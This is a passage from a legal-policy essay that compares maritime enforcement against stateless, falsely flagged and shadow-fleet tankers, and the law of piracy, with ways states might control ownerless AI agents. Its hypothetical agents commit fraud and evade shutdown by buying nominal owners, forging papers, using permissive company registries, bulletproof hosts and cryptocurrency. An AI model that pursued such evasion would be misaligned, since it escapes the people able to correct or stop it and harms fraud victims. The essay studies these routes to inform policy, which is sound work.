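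A more recent ruling has put this strategy in doubt. The Maritime Executive's *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the government's forfeiture case against another tanker, the Skipper. The government had kept the ship in international waters off Texas and sued in Washington, relying partly on a rule for property in a "foreign country". The judge held that the high seas are not a foreign country. The government can appeal, and it says that if Washington is the wrong place to sue, no American court may be the right one. It had already sold the Skipper's cargo of about 1.8 million barrels of oil.

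### After the boarding

The EU missions have no court of their own and usually let a ship go once they have checked its papers. The Midag was inspected in the Mediterranean on 13 November and was north of Algeria two days later, still heading west, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). The mission that boarded the Soufia 1 said its findings could support new sanctions or action by the authorities at the ship's next port. That may cause trouble for the owner later, but an owner who chooses ports carefully can keep a tanker trading.

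Article 110's right of visit settles what one government may do to a ship without wronging another government. To punish anyone, a court also needs a national law that creates an offence and sets a penalty. France has such a law. The Brussels Times' *Suspected Russian ghost tanker to be released, owner fined* (2026) reports that a court on the French island of Réunion convicted the DF Peak's owner of failing to prove the ship's flag, an offence under the French Transport Code. The company paid a $1 million fine and promised to find a new flag, and France released the ship while it still had none.

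A plea deal ended the Tagor case in much the same way. A court in Brest convicted the captain of the Boracay in his absence and sentenced him to a year in prison. The tanker had left within days of its boarding and now carries Russian oil as the Phoenix, according to an article by Miro Sedlák for CEPA, a Washington think tank. France can therefore impose penalties over a missing flag, but so far it has rarely taken the ship out of service.

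India relied on more general laws. Its coast guard stopped the three tankers about 100 nautical miles off Mumbai, and police opened a case citing the penal code and laws on customs, petroleum and shipping. Agarwal doubts that all of these apply so far from shore, and cannot see what basis they provide for holding the Stellar Ruby, whose Iranian flag nobody had challenged. Britain and the Netherlands were considering new laws on boarding, seizing and confiscating such ships when Agarwal wrote.

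Keeping a ship is also expensive and sometimes dangerous. In December 2026, more than five months after it was boarded, the Smyrtos was still anchored off the south coast of England with about 113,400 tonnes of Russian crude on board. Schuler (2026), in *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*, reports that the government had not contacted the owners about moving it or settled who would pay to unload it. Local people worried that winter storms would cause a spill. Sedlák had expected the ship to be back at sea soon, but Britain seems to have found releasing it and disposing of it equally hard.

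India fared worse with the three tankers it detained. Their owners abandoned the crews, and the Bombay High Court agreed to send about 50 sailors home. On 5 July a monsoon storm dragged the ships towards the shore, and the Al Jafzia, which had nobody on board, ran aground. The Maritime Executive's *Three Iran-Linked Tankers Detained in India Driven Toward Shore in Monsoon* also reports that the Al Jafzia had falsely claimed four registries since 2024. Keeping a seized ship can be expensive. Ireland spent three years and 16 million euros on the Matthew, a cargo ship seized in a drug case, before getting rid of it.

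A new flag can end a case altogether. Swedish officers boarded the Sea Owl 1 in March and found that its Comorian flag was false. In May its operators tried to register it in Cameroon, but that registration was invalid too. In October Equatorial Guinea confirmed directly to Sweden that it had registered the ship, and Sweden lifted its ban after nearly seven months. Prosecutors had already closed their investigations of two of its captains, as Schuler (2026), in *Sweden Releases Sanctioned Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker After Seven-Month Detention*, recounts. The ship remained on the EU's sanctions list, but that was not a reason to hold it. (Some registers are themselves fake, and many tankers have moved to Russia's, which makes the value of a flag a separate problem.)

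A valid flag can protect a ship even when the damage is serious. Finland took the Eagle S, a tanker with a Cook Islands flag, into its waters in December 2024 after a power cable and four communication lines were cut. A Helsinki court dismissed the case against the captain and two officers because the damage occurred outside Finland's territorial sea. It held that only the flag state or the officers' home countries could try them. An appeals court reopened the case in September 2026.

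The boardings have made the shadow fleet's business riskier but have not stopped it. Sanctioned shadow tankers still carried 69 per cent of Russia's seaborne crude exports in October 2026, according to research that Schuler cites.

### Flags, captains and copies

To apply these rules to software, a court or legislature would first have to decide what counts as an agent's flag. No state has a register that gives AI agents a nationality, so every agent is flagless, including a harmless one that books hotels for its owner. A missing flag is suspicious at sea because almost every merchant ship has one. The International Maritime Organization has identified 587 ships with false flags, gCaptain reports, in a world fleet of roughly 100,000.

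The closest equivalent to a ship's flag is a person or company that accepts responsibility for the agent. An agent that opens a cloud account in the name of a firm that has never heard of it would resemble a ship with a false flag. One that names a Canadian owner to its host in Frankfurt and a Brazilian owner to its host in Singapore would resemble a ship with two flags. A law could treat both agents as ownerless, much as Article 92 allows a ship with two flags to be treated as having no nationality. But that law would be about private owners, and would not connect the agent to a state as registration connects a ship to Panama.

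Boarding a ship would correspond to inspecting an agent's machine or cloud account. A naval officer can question the captain, examine the ship's papers and check its International Maritime Organization number, which normally stays with the hull when the ship changes its name or flag. Investigators have traced the Midag to its earlier name, Midas, and its Panamanian flag. A copy of an agent has no such permanent number, and it may have written its own account records. The most useful check would be to ask the supposed owner directly, as Sweden did with Equatorial Guinea.

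A larger difference is that Copy C has no captain to prosecute. Most of the prosecutions after these boardings were of captains. Britain has charged the captain of the Smyrtos with evading sanctions, although it has not decided what to do with the oil. If Copy C's developers are dead or untraceable, the power to prosecute is useless, and the only power that matters is the power to seize the copy or switch it off, about which international law is least clear.

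Seized software would be much easier to hold than a seized ship. A government could store a copy's files on a disk in a locked room, without having to feed a crew or unload oil. But unlike the owner of the DF Peak, an agent would have little reason to pay to get a seized copy back.

For an agent, the equivalent of changing flags would be finding a new owner. Suppose a state passes a law that lets officials switch off any ownerless agent. An agent with money could pay someone to form a company and claim ownership of the agent, perhaps within a day. If the law worked like the Swedish ban on the Sea Owl 1, officials would then have to leave the agent alone. The state could at least send orders to the company, although it might be an empty shell. A better law would let officials finish acting against an agent even if an owner appeared partway through, which is roughly what the United States wanted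 to do with the Marinera.

### Twelve miles from shore

None of this would let a foreign state act against copy C, because copy C's location is not comparable to that of the Soufia 1, which was about 70 nautical miles off Oman. If the tanker had been seven miles off, in Oman's territorial sea, Article 110 would not have applied. Oman could have boarded it, but the Spanish frigate would have needed Oman's permission to do so, however certain its crew was that the tanker had no flag.

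Two rules normally protect a ship from foreign police. The first protects its flag state's authority over it, and the second protects the territory of whatever state it is in. A stateless ship on the high seas has neither protection. In a harbour, it still has the second, so the harbour state can keep foreign police out. An ownerless agent is like the ship in harbour because its copies run on machines on land, within some state's territory.

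This limit applies even under the broadest theory of jurisdiction over stateless ships. *Molvan* and *Marino-Garcia* both concerned ships on the high seas. The American drug statute also covers ships in another country's territorial waters, but only if that country consents. A state that fully accepts the Any State Theory could prosecute copy C's developers if they came within its reach. It still could not send officers or a disabling command to the machine without the host state's permission or some other legal justification.

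The theory adds little for the other copies either. Copy A's host state does not need it, and foreign technicians could act against copy B only if its host state invited them. Article 110 does not help with copy D. It lets a warship act on a reasonable suspicion about a ship's nationality, but it does not excuse a navy that wrongly believes it is outside foreign waters.

If an agent ran on a stateless ship on the high seas, the rules would apply without any analogy. Under the Any State Theory, a warship's crew who boarded the ship could also shut down its computers. Under the other theory, they would need a link to their own country to do so, such as fraud victims there.

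### Denying protection to an unclaimed agent

The reasoning in *Molvan* is still useful inside a state's own territory. When a government shuts down an agent that belongs to a foreign company, the company's home state may object that the government has mistreated one of its nationals. If the agent belongs to nobody, no foreign government can make that complaint. The host, and other customers who lose data in the shutdown, could still complain, and so could their home states.

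A legislature could go further and declare that an agent has no legal claim to keep running unless a person or company vouches for it. Agents have no such claim now, but a clear rule would give a cloud company a good reason to close an unvouched agent's account, and an official a ground for ordering it to, even if the agent had only done honest bookkeeping. A possible model is the French offence of failing to prove a ship's flag, which puts the burden on whoever operates the ship. A similar law could require whoever pays for an agent's hosting to show who is responsible for it. For an ownerless agent, the useful penalty would be disconnection, since nobody may come forward to pay a fine.

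Officials could also adapt a practical test from the American drug statute. They would ask the owner named on an account to confirm that the agent is theirs, and treat the agent as ownerless if no clear confirmation arrives. The *Dávila-Reyes* case shows the danger of that rule, because Costa Rica said only that it could not tell whether the speedboat was Costa Rican. Similarly, if the owner of a small translation business missed an official email while in hospital, a strict deadline would cause their agent to be treated as ownerless.

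Article 110 has a fairer procedure for such mistakes. The officer checks the ship's papers before searching it, and the boarding state pays compensation if it had no good reason for suspicion. With software, officials could suspend a copy, preserve its files, and wait a few days for anyone with a claim to come forward before deleting anything. If the translator came back from hospital with proof of ownership, the state could restore the agent and compensate her for the lost work.

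## What do open ship registries show about agents with a nominal legal home?

A tanker with a valid flag is safe from most boardings, even if the state that issued the flag has never inspected it. Many ships get their flags from *open registries*, which accept foreign-owned ships with few or no ties to the country. An AI agent could get a similar nominal legal home by acquiring a company in a state that makes few checks. On paper the agent would have an owner and an address, but there might be no person who could direct it or switch it off.

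### What an open registry sells

Suppose a Greek family buys a tanker and wants a Liberian flag. The family forms a Liberian company to own the ship, sends the registry proof of ownership and safety certificates, and pays a fee and an annual tax based on the ship's size. Nobody has to visit Liberia. An American company runs the registry from Virginia, and private firms called classification societies survey the ship on Liberia's behalf.

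The family gets low, predictable taxes and can hire a crew from any country. The company can also make it hard to find out who owns the ship. Some owners have used foreign flags for political reasons. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* recounts that before the United States entered the Second World War, American ships carried supplies to European allies under Panama's flag because the Neutrality Act kept US-flagged ships out of the war zone.

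More than half of the world's merchant tonnage now sails under open flags. *Maritime and other transport*, from the UN trade body UNCTAD, puts the Liberian fleet at 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of the weight ships can carry) at the start of 2026, Panama's at 350 million and the Marshall Islands' at 318 million. Together the three have about 45 per cent of world capacity. Greek shipowners own more tonnage than those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping institute ISL.

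An open registry can be careful. The worst problems are in small registries and fake ones. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, scores flag states on 19 criteria, such as how often their ships fail inspections. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that none of the five largest open registries had more than one potential weakness. Shipowners are not neutral judges of the flags they use, but a large registry has a reason to protect its reputation, because its customers want a flag that ports and banks trust.

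### Duties that other states cannot enforce

Under Article 94 of UNCLOS, a flag state must effectively control its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. It has to keep a register, have the ships surveyed, make sure each has a qualified master, and hold an inquiry after a serious accident. Article 91 lets every state set its own conditions for granting its flag but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. It doesn't define the link or name a penalty for lacking one.

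Guinea tried to use this requirement in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*. In October 1997 its patrol boats seized the Saiga, a tanker that flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state, and sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. A Cypriot company owned the ship, a Scottish one managed it, a Swiss one had chartered it, and its crew were Ukrainian. Guinea argued that there was no genuine link between the ship and Saint Vincent, so it did not have to recognise Saint Vincent's right to bring a claim.

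The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this in 1999. It held that the genuine link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A state that suspects neglect may report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate and act if it thinks action appropriate. The tribunal ordered Guinea to pay about 2.1 million dollars. Bouyayachen explains in *Is the Captain a Code?* that the tribunal also treated the ship, its cargo and everyone involved in operating it as a single unit linked to the flag state. Saint Vincent could therefore claim on behalf of Ukrainian sailors who might never have been there.

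The UN had already tried to specify what the link between a ship and its flag state requires. Its 1986 Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships would have required a flag state's nationals to share in owning or crewing its ships, and each owner to have a representative in the country. The convention has not entered into force, because it needed 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage and only about 15 joined.

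Autonomous ships have revived debate about the genuine link between a ship and its flag state. Bouyayachen proposes that the link depend on whether the state can supervise and audit the ship's software, wherever the servers are. Stępień and Rivera León (2025), in *Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping*, suggest giving more weight to the place on shore from which people operate the ship. Both ideas would improve on a link that exists only on paper. For an ownerless agent, however, the first would require a state to audit software whose makers may be dead or unknown, and the second would not help because the agent has no control room.

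### Ships that claim a flag they do not have

Some ships have no registration and broadcast a country's name anyway. Others have bought papers from fake registries, whose operators pretend to act for a government. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first took the problem to the International Maritime Organization (IMO) in 2017, after about 73 ships had used its flag fraudulently, according to IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*.

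The number of falsely flagged ships has grown quickly since governments began sanctioning tankers. *What Is a False Flag Vessel, and Why Is the Problem Growing?* (2026), by Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, reports that the IMO's database listed 470 such ships at the end of 2025 and 580 by the middle of 2026. Windward has identified 22 fraudulent registries. Early in 2026, the most popular one claimed to represent the Netherlands Antilles, a country that ceased to exist in 2010. *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), by the energy research group CREA, found that 18 falsely flagged ships carried 830 million euros' worth of Russian oil in September 2025.

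Governments often learn about the fraud late. Malawi, which is landlocked, asked the IMO in July 2025 to act against the fraudsters, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia's Shadow Fleet Increases False Flags to Evade Sanctions*. The Kyrgyz Republic, also landlocked, sent a similar warning a year later, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*. Criminals misused the flags of nearly 40 states in the year to April 2026. The IMO's legal committee has approved guidelines on checking ships before registration, but The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026) notes that there are no binding international rules on registration.

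An agent could do the same by giving its host a forged certificate of incorporation. The host could catch a crude forgery in minutes by looking up the company in the official register. But the lookup would not catch an agent that used a real company's name and number without the company's knowledge, the way these tankers use the names of real countries.

### Strict registries and the Russian flag

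Registries can remove ships, and several have done so under pressure from Western governments. Panama and other cooperative registries have struck off hundreds of sanctioned ships, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*. Lloyd's List reports that Panama's fleet shrank by only 1.9 per cent while the registry was removing these ships and setting new age limits.

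Many of the ships moved to registries with looser checks. USM's *Over 50% of sanctioned vessels sail under false flags* reports that Gambia's fleet grew by 574 per cent in 2025 and Benin's by almost 50,000 per cent, so Benin must have started with very few ships. When small registries came under pressure too, more ships turned to false flags, which exposed them to boarding. MIR Online's *Why Russia’s Shadow Fleet Is Harder To Stop Than It Looks* argues that British marines could lawfully board the Smyrtos in June 2026 only because Cameroon had quietly removed it from its register.

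Owners then turned to Russia's flag, which Western navies were less willing to ignore. Windward counted about 60 tankers that moved from fraudulent registries to Russia's register in the first half of 2026. In February, the company had predicted that at least 120 falsely flagged tankers would switch within months, according to *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry* (Schuler, 2026).

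ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, concludes that the Russian flag removes the legal ground European states have relied on to board these tankers. But the flag also ends the pretence that Russia has nothing to do with them, so other governments know whom to hold responsible if one spills its oil.

A government that persuades respectable company registers to expel agents will probably see a similar sequence. The agents would move to laxer registers, then use forged papers, and some might end up under the protection of a state that finds them useful. Protected agents would be hard to stop, but they would no longer be ownerless in practice, and the dispute would be between governments.

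### The Eagle S

A weak flag state matters most when its ship harms someone else. The Eagle S, for example, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres and damaged five cables off Finland. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), the Finnish authorities asked the crew about the anchors after the first cable failed. The crew gave false answers and sailed on, and the anchor damaged four more cables.

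The Helsinki District Court dismissed the case against the Eagle S officers in October 2025 because it classed the cable damage as an "incident of navigation" under Article 97, which reserves such cases for the flag state and the officers' home countries. Henrik Ringbom, a Finnish professor of maritime law, objected that a ship whose flag state did not care could now break cables without consequences (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*).

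The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed this decision on 27 August 2026. According to a summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases, the court reasoned that the alleged crime happened in Finland as well as on the ship, because the damage took effect in Finland. Both Finland and the Cook Islands could therefore prosecute it. Article 97 would have barred Finland from prosecuting if this had been an accident. The court accepted that the anchor might have fallen by accident, but not that dragging it for more than three hours after misleading the authorities could be accidental.

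The court sent the case back for trial, but the three officers had already left Finland. Prosecutors had more success with the Fitburg, a cargo ship registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, whose captain and boatswain had to stay in the country. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the district court sentenced the captain to three and a half years and the boatswain to two years and ten months for deliberately damaging two cables. Perälä's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* (2026) reports that the court found it had jurisdiction because the crimes were intentional and their consequences appeared in Finland. The captain plans to appeal.

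When a case is left to the flag state, the penalties can be very small. The Newnew Polar Bear, a Hong Kong-flagged ship, broke a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia in October 2023. Hong Kong held its captain from 2024 and charged him with criminal damage. Prosecutors dropped that charge in November 2026, reportedly because they could not find key witnesses (Mok, 2026, *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages*). The captain and the shipping company received fines totaling about 700 dollars for minor breaches, while the repairs had cost at least 35 million euros.

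Article 97 covers only ships, and no similar treaty reserves cases about an agent to the state where its company is registered. Registering the company in a permissive state would therefore not remove Portugal's claim to jurisdiction over the fraud in Lisbon. But Portugal would first have to catch the people who released the agent, as Finland has learned with the officers of the Eagle S.

### Inspecting ships whatever their flag

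Coastal states found a better remedy for careless flag states, which was to police ships in their own ports. A ship that chooses to enter a port accepts local conditions. Under *port state control*, officials inspect foreign ships and can hold them until the owner fixes dangerous faults. Under the main shipping treaties, inspectors must give no better treatment to ships from states that never joined, so an owner gains nothing by choosing the flag of one of those states.

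Port authorities also share their inspection results. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, which covers most of Europe's coast and Canada, each ship gets a risk rating based on its type, age, flag and past inspections. High-risk ships are inspected about every six months, and low-risk ships every two or three years. An inspector starts with the certificates and looks further if something seems wrong. After repeated detentions, a ship with a poorly rated flag can lose access to every port in the region.

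In 2023 inspectors carried out about 17,000 inspections under the Paris Memorandum on port state control and detained the ship in roughly 4 per cent of them. Each day in detention costs the owner money, and each detention counts against the flag's record, so registries have a commercial reason to expel substandard ships. Port inspections have probably done more to improve the large open registries than the requirement of a genuine link between ship and flag state.

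Port inspections work only on ships that need to use the inspecting ports. A tanker that carries sanctioned oil from Russia to a willing buyer can avoid strict inspectors for years. Port authorities in different regions also rate flags differently. According to Lloyd's List, Panama is on the Paris agreement's grey list, for flags with middling records, but on the white list of its Asian counterpart, the Tokyo Memorandum.

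### Companies with no members

Company law offers something close to a flag of convenience. Wyoming charges 100 dollars to form a limited liability company (LLC) and does not publish the owners' names. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from having to report their owners to the federal government. An LLC can open a bank account, sign a hosting contract and sue.

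An LLC normally has at least one *member*, a person or company that owns it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that an LLC could continue to exist with no members. For example, a woman could form an LLC as its only member and sign an operating agreement, the company's internal contract, that commits it to do whatever a particular program decides. She could then give the company money and resign. The agreement would remain in force, so the program would control a company that can own property, even though the law does not treat the program as a person.

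Many American LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. If a court disagreed, two companies could each become the only member of the other, so neither would be without a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that legislatures wrote these statutes for companies with people behind them, and that courts would not let a gap in the drafting defeat that purpose. Scherer is probably right about how a judge would treat a company that had defrauded savers. But no reported case has tested the arrangement, and an agent that pays its bills might never be taken to court.

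Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, thought Bayern's method could work and feared that criminals would use it. LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that states would be slow to ban such companies because they compete for registration fees, and that a company banned in one state could register in another. Open ship registries grew through the same kind of competition.

Wyoming and the Marshall Islands have passed laws that partly accommodate companies run by software. Wyoming's 2021 law for DAOs originally let one declare itself "algorithmically managed", but a DAO was still supposed to have members and software that somebody could update. The Marshall Islands passed a similar law in 2022, with identity checks for large holders of a DAO's voting rights. An American company, International Registries, already helped the country run its ship registry and a register for foreign-owned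 companies. Neither law clearly permits an ownerless agent to have its own company, but both show that small jurisdictions will sell new legal forms to customers who live elsewhere.

An agent may not need Bayern's theory if it can pay a stranger to be the company's member on paper. The company would then satisfy every statute, but the stranger might not know what the agent was doing or how to stop it. Requiring every company to have a human member would prevent Bayern's arrangement but not this one.

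Either kind of company would protect an agent less than a flag protects a ship, because the state hosting copy A could still switch off the machine it runs on. The company would also help the authorities a little, because it must have a local address where court papers can be served. Ooki DAO had no such address. Wyoming could also dissolve the company, but the copies would keep running, just as the Smyrtos stayed afloat after Cameroon removed it from its register.

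### Hosts that ignore complaints

The company that hosts an agent may supervise it as little as the state where it is registered. *Bulletproof hosts* rent out servers and promise to ignore complaints about their customers. They charge more than ordinary hosts and often accept cryptocurrency without asking for a name, which would suit an ownerless agent with enough cryptocurrency to pay them.

Some of these hosts operate inside states that want to stop them. CyberBunker ran its servers from a former military bunker in western Germany until police raided it in September 2019. In 2021 a court convicted eight people of forming a criminal organisation. It did not convict them of aiding their customers' crimes, because prosecutors had not proved that they knew about each one. The German authorities had the legal power to act against the building, but they took years to gather enough evidence to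 use it.

Other hosts operate where the local authorities leave them alone, as copy C's host does. Foreign governments can sanction such a host, but it can change its name and papers much as a tanker changes flags. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host that had served ransomware gangs. Aeza began moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, a British company that the United States and Britain sanctioned in November.

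### Cloud, payment and network companies as ports

Under port state control, a state can inspect a foreign ship that uses its ports, whatever the ship's papers say. A similar check on agents could be made through the machines they run on, which an agent needs all the time, while a ship can spend weeks at sea between ports. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell about 60 per cent of the world's cloud computing infrastructure. If all three refused any customer that could not produce a responsible person, and told each other whom they had refused, an agent without such a person would lose its easiest places to run, whatever company it claimed to belong to.

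A port inspector works for the state and loses nothing by detaining a ship, but a cloud company that turns away an agent loses a paying customer, and strict checks may drive away honest customers too. The agent could also try thousands of smaller hosts. A tanker carrying 100,000 tonnes of oil needs a suitable port to unload, whereas a copy of an agent that has its own weights can run on any sufficiently powerful computer that someone will rent to it.

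Payment companies may be harder to avoid. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails and traced the payments. Three banks handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the advertised products. A seller of fake pills can replace a blocked website in hours, but finding a new bank that will process card payments takes much longer. Cutting off payments would work against an agent that sells translations to ordinary businesses, which mostly pay by card or bank transfer, but would do much less against one that persuades its victims to pay in cryptocurrency.

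Network companies can act against hosts when nobody else can. In November 2008, two of them disconnected McColo, a Californian host whose customers controlled much of the world's spam. Spam fell by more than half almost at once, then recovered over the following months as the spammers moved elsewhere. Networks outside copy C's host state could refuse to carry its host's traffic. They would not need the host state's permission, because they would be acting only on their own equipment. However, this would also cut off the host's honest customers, and copy C could escape by paying for a machine somewhere else before the networks agreed to act.

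## Could any state prosecute, as with piracy?

Refusing to host an agent or process its payments punishes nobody for the frauds it has already committed. Criminal courts can punish people, but usually only in a state with some connection to the crime. Piracy is one of a few exceptions. If Somali pirates seize a Maltese ship in the Indian Ocean, India may try them even if nobody on board was Indian. If a harmful ownerless agent fell under the same rule, one willing state could deal with it even if every other state ignored it.

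### Crimes that any state may try

*Universal jurisdiction* is a state's power to try crimes that foreigners committed abroad against other foreigners. For centuries it covered only piracy, according to *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* (Kontorovich, 2019). States later added the slave trade and, after the Second World War, genocide, torture and other atrocities, but they have never added fraud or hacking.

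Piracy happens where no state is sovereign, so many pirates would escape if only the states they had harmed could try them. That is a better reason to let any state prosecute piracy than the usual one, that crimes any state can prosecute are terrible enough to harm all of humanity. The usual reason fits genocide better, since few people ever thought piracy the worst of crimes.

Kontorovich adds the more practical reason that pirates hide where they come from. In *United States v. Holmes* (1820), a crew had sailed from Buenos Aires without papers and captured what seemed to be a Spanish ship. One of the captains was American and the crew's ship came from Baltimore, but prosecutors could not prove the nationality of the crew's ship. The US Supreme Court made the defendants prove it instead.

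A rule like the one in *Holmes* could help against people who release agents anonymously. Prosecutors might be able to show who wrote an agent without knowing which country the writer was in when it started running. The other two reasons apply poorly to an agent, because fraud is not an atrocity and its copies run in places that have police and courts.

### The definition of piracy

Article 101 of UNCLOS, reproduced in the United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS*, defines piracy narrowly. The main form is an illegal act of violence, detention or depredation (plunder) committed for private ends by the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft. The act must take place on the high seas, against another ship or aircraft or the people or property on board. Copy B sends false invoices from a data centre on land, so its conduct does not meet most of this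 definition.

Sending a false invoice involves no violence. "Depredation" normally means taking things by force, though a prosecutor might stretch it to cover emptying someone's bank account. An agent that locked a ship's controls until the owner paid a ransom would come closer to piracy, since it would be detaining the ship.

The requirement of private ends is the easiest to meet. Jannik Neumann's *Adding Fuel to the Fire?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) follows the law professor Douglas Guilfoyle in reading it to mean that no state sanctioned the act. This is one reason Russia is wrong to call European states' seizures of shadow fleet tankers piracy. No state sanctions an ownerless agent, so its acts would count as private unless a government was secretly running it.

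But a program is neither crew nor passenger. If an agent took over an unmanned cargo ship and rammed another vessel, there might be nobody on board who could commit piracy. Article 103 doesn't help, because it defines a pirate ship by the intentions of the "persons in dominant control".

Piracy also normally requires two ships. In October 1985, Palestinian gunmen who had boarded the Italian cruise liner Achille Lauro as passengers hijacked it and murdered an American. Many lawyers doubted that this was piracy, because the attackers had not come from another ship. States responded in 1988 with a separate treaty on violence against ships, the SUA Convention.

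Finally, an attack counts as piracy only in certain places. *Countering Piracy off Somalia* (Roach, 2010) explains that the law of piracy covers the high seas and the exclusive economic zone but not the territorial sea. The same raid seven miles from shore is armed robbery, which is mainly the coastal state's responsibility. Article 101 also covers attacks in a place "outside the jurisdiction of any State", but neither Lisbon nor a data centre is such a place.

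Article 101 also covers people who incite or intentionally facilitate piracy. It would not reach whoever released the agent, because there would be no piracy to incite or facilitate. The Institut de Droit International (2023), a learned society of international lawyers, has asked whether the definition of piracy is too narrow even for modern crime at sea, and noted that broadening it would mean amending UNCLOS.

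### Seizing and trying pirates under Article 105

Under Article 105, any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, arrest the people on board and take the property. The seizing state's courts may then decide the penalties and what happens to the ship. Article 110 does not grant these powers of seizure and prosecution over stateless ships.

No other universal crime works this way. *An Empirical Examination of Universal Jurisdiction for Piracy* (Kontorovich and Art, 2010) points out that for torture or genocide, a state may try a suspect it has caught but gains no power to make arrests abroad. In 1960 Israeli agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Argentina. An Israeli court convicted him, relying partly on universal jurisdiction, but the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation to Argentina for the kidnapping.

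If states added fraud by ownerless agents to the list of universal crimes, every country's courts could try the people responsible, but this would not let their police enter the building where copy C runs. Article 105 lets states both seize pirate ships and try the pirates only because pirates operate outside every state's territory.

### Seventeen prosecutions for 1,158 attacks

States rarely use universal jurisdiction even against pirates. Kontorovich and Art examined more than 4,000 reports of incidents at sea, mostly from the International Maritime Organization and the International Maritime Bureau, an industry body. They excluded attacks in territorial waters and found 1,158 attacks and attempts between 1998 and 2009 that any state could have prosecuted. They searched for criminal cases in states that had no connection to the attack, counting each case once regardless of the number of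 defendants.

| Period | Attacks | Prosecutions under universal jurisdiction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 754 | 4 | 0.53% |
| 2008–2009 | 404 | 13 | 3.22% |
| Whole period | 1,158 | 17 | 1.47% |

The true rate is probably lower still, because shipping companies don't report every attack. The figures leave out prosecutions by states with a connection to the attack, such as the flag state, so they don't measure how often pirates went unpunished. But the reports mentioned investigations by local authorities in fewer than 150 of the 1,158 cases.

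Kenya brought 13 of the 17 prosecutions, all against suspects whom foreign navies had handed over. In India's only case in the study, over the hijacked ship Alondra Rainbow, a Mumbai court convicted 15 men in 2003. An appeals court acquitted them two years later. By then, the ship's master was refusing to identify them.

A lack of warships only partly explains this record. After attacks off Somalia surged in 2008, more than 20 countries sent naval forces, which often disarmed suspects and let them go. The British navy caught 66 suspects in 2009 and freed them all. That December, the Dutch navy released a group of suspects even though their victims had photographed them, because the European Union could not find a country willing to try them. Jack Lang, a UN adviser on piracy, reported that states had prosecuted about a third of captured pirates up to early 2010 but fewer than a tenth since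 autumn 2010, according to Bruxelles2's *The impunity of pirates and the risk of destabilization* (2011).

Prosecution did become more common. Kontorovich counts more than 400 pirates prosecuted in at least 15 countries over the following years. In most of these cases the pirates had attacked a ship flying the prosecuting state's flag, so the state did not need universal jurisdiction. When states did rely on it, they usually had some other interest in the case. South Korea, for example, tried four Somalis for hijacking a Norwegian-owned tanker with a Maltese flag. A Korean company operated the ship, and Koreans were the largest group in the crew.

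India has recently become more willing to prosecute. In July 2026 a Mumbai court sentenced 44 Somalis to life imprisonment for hijacking a Maltese-flagged cargo ship and an Iranian-flagged fishing boat. allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) calls these the first convictions under India's anti-piracy law of 2022. India had little connection to either ship, but its navy had rescued the crews. The Pioneer's *Special court sentences 44 Somalian pirates to life imprisonment* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the pirates on the fishing boat had also fired on Indian warships.

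States use universal jurisdiction over atrocities even more rarely. Kontorovich cites a study by Máximo Langer, a law professor, which found that complainants or authorities had accused 1,051 people in such cases since Eichmann's trial, and that fewer than 3 per cent of them stood trial.

Kontorovich attributes the pattern to cost. A state that tries foreign pirates pays for the trial, the interpreters and the prison, while every shipping nation benefits, so each state would rather wait for another to act. A prosecutor in Hamburg said that German courts "cannot, and should not, act as World Police".

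States would face the same choice over a fraud by copy B. Portugal would have a reason to pay for a trial because its residents lost money, but those losses would already give it jurisdiction. A state with no victims would need universal jurisdiction to prosecute, and would have little reason to use it.

The response off Somalia suggests that a severe enough crisis can change this. But Kontorovich and Art think that response depended on the collapse of Somalia's government, and the weak government that replaced it welcomed foreign navies. Malaysia and Indonesia also had serious piracy, yet they rejected an American offer to send forces to hunt pirates in the Strait of Malacca. Copy C's host state, which has a working government and refuses every request, is more like Malaysia than Somalia.

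### Trying someone who is not there

Whoever released an ownerless agent may be in hiding, or in a state that will not hand them over. It is unsettled whether a state can use universal jurisdiction against someone outside its territory.

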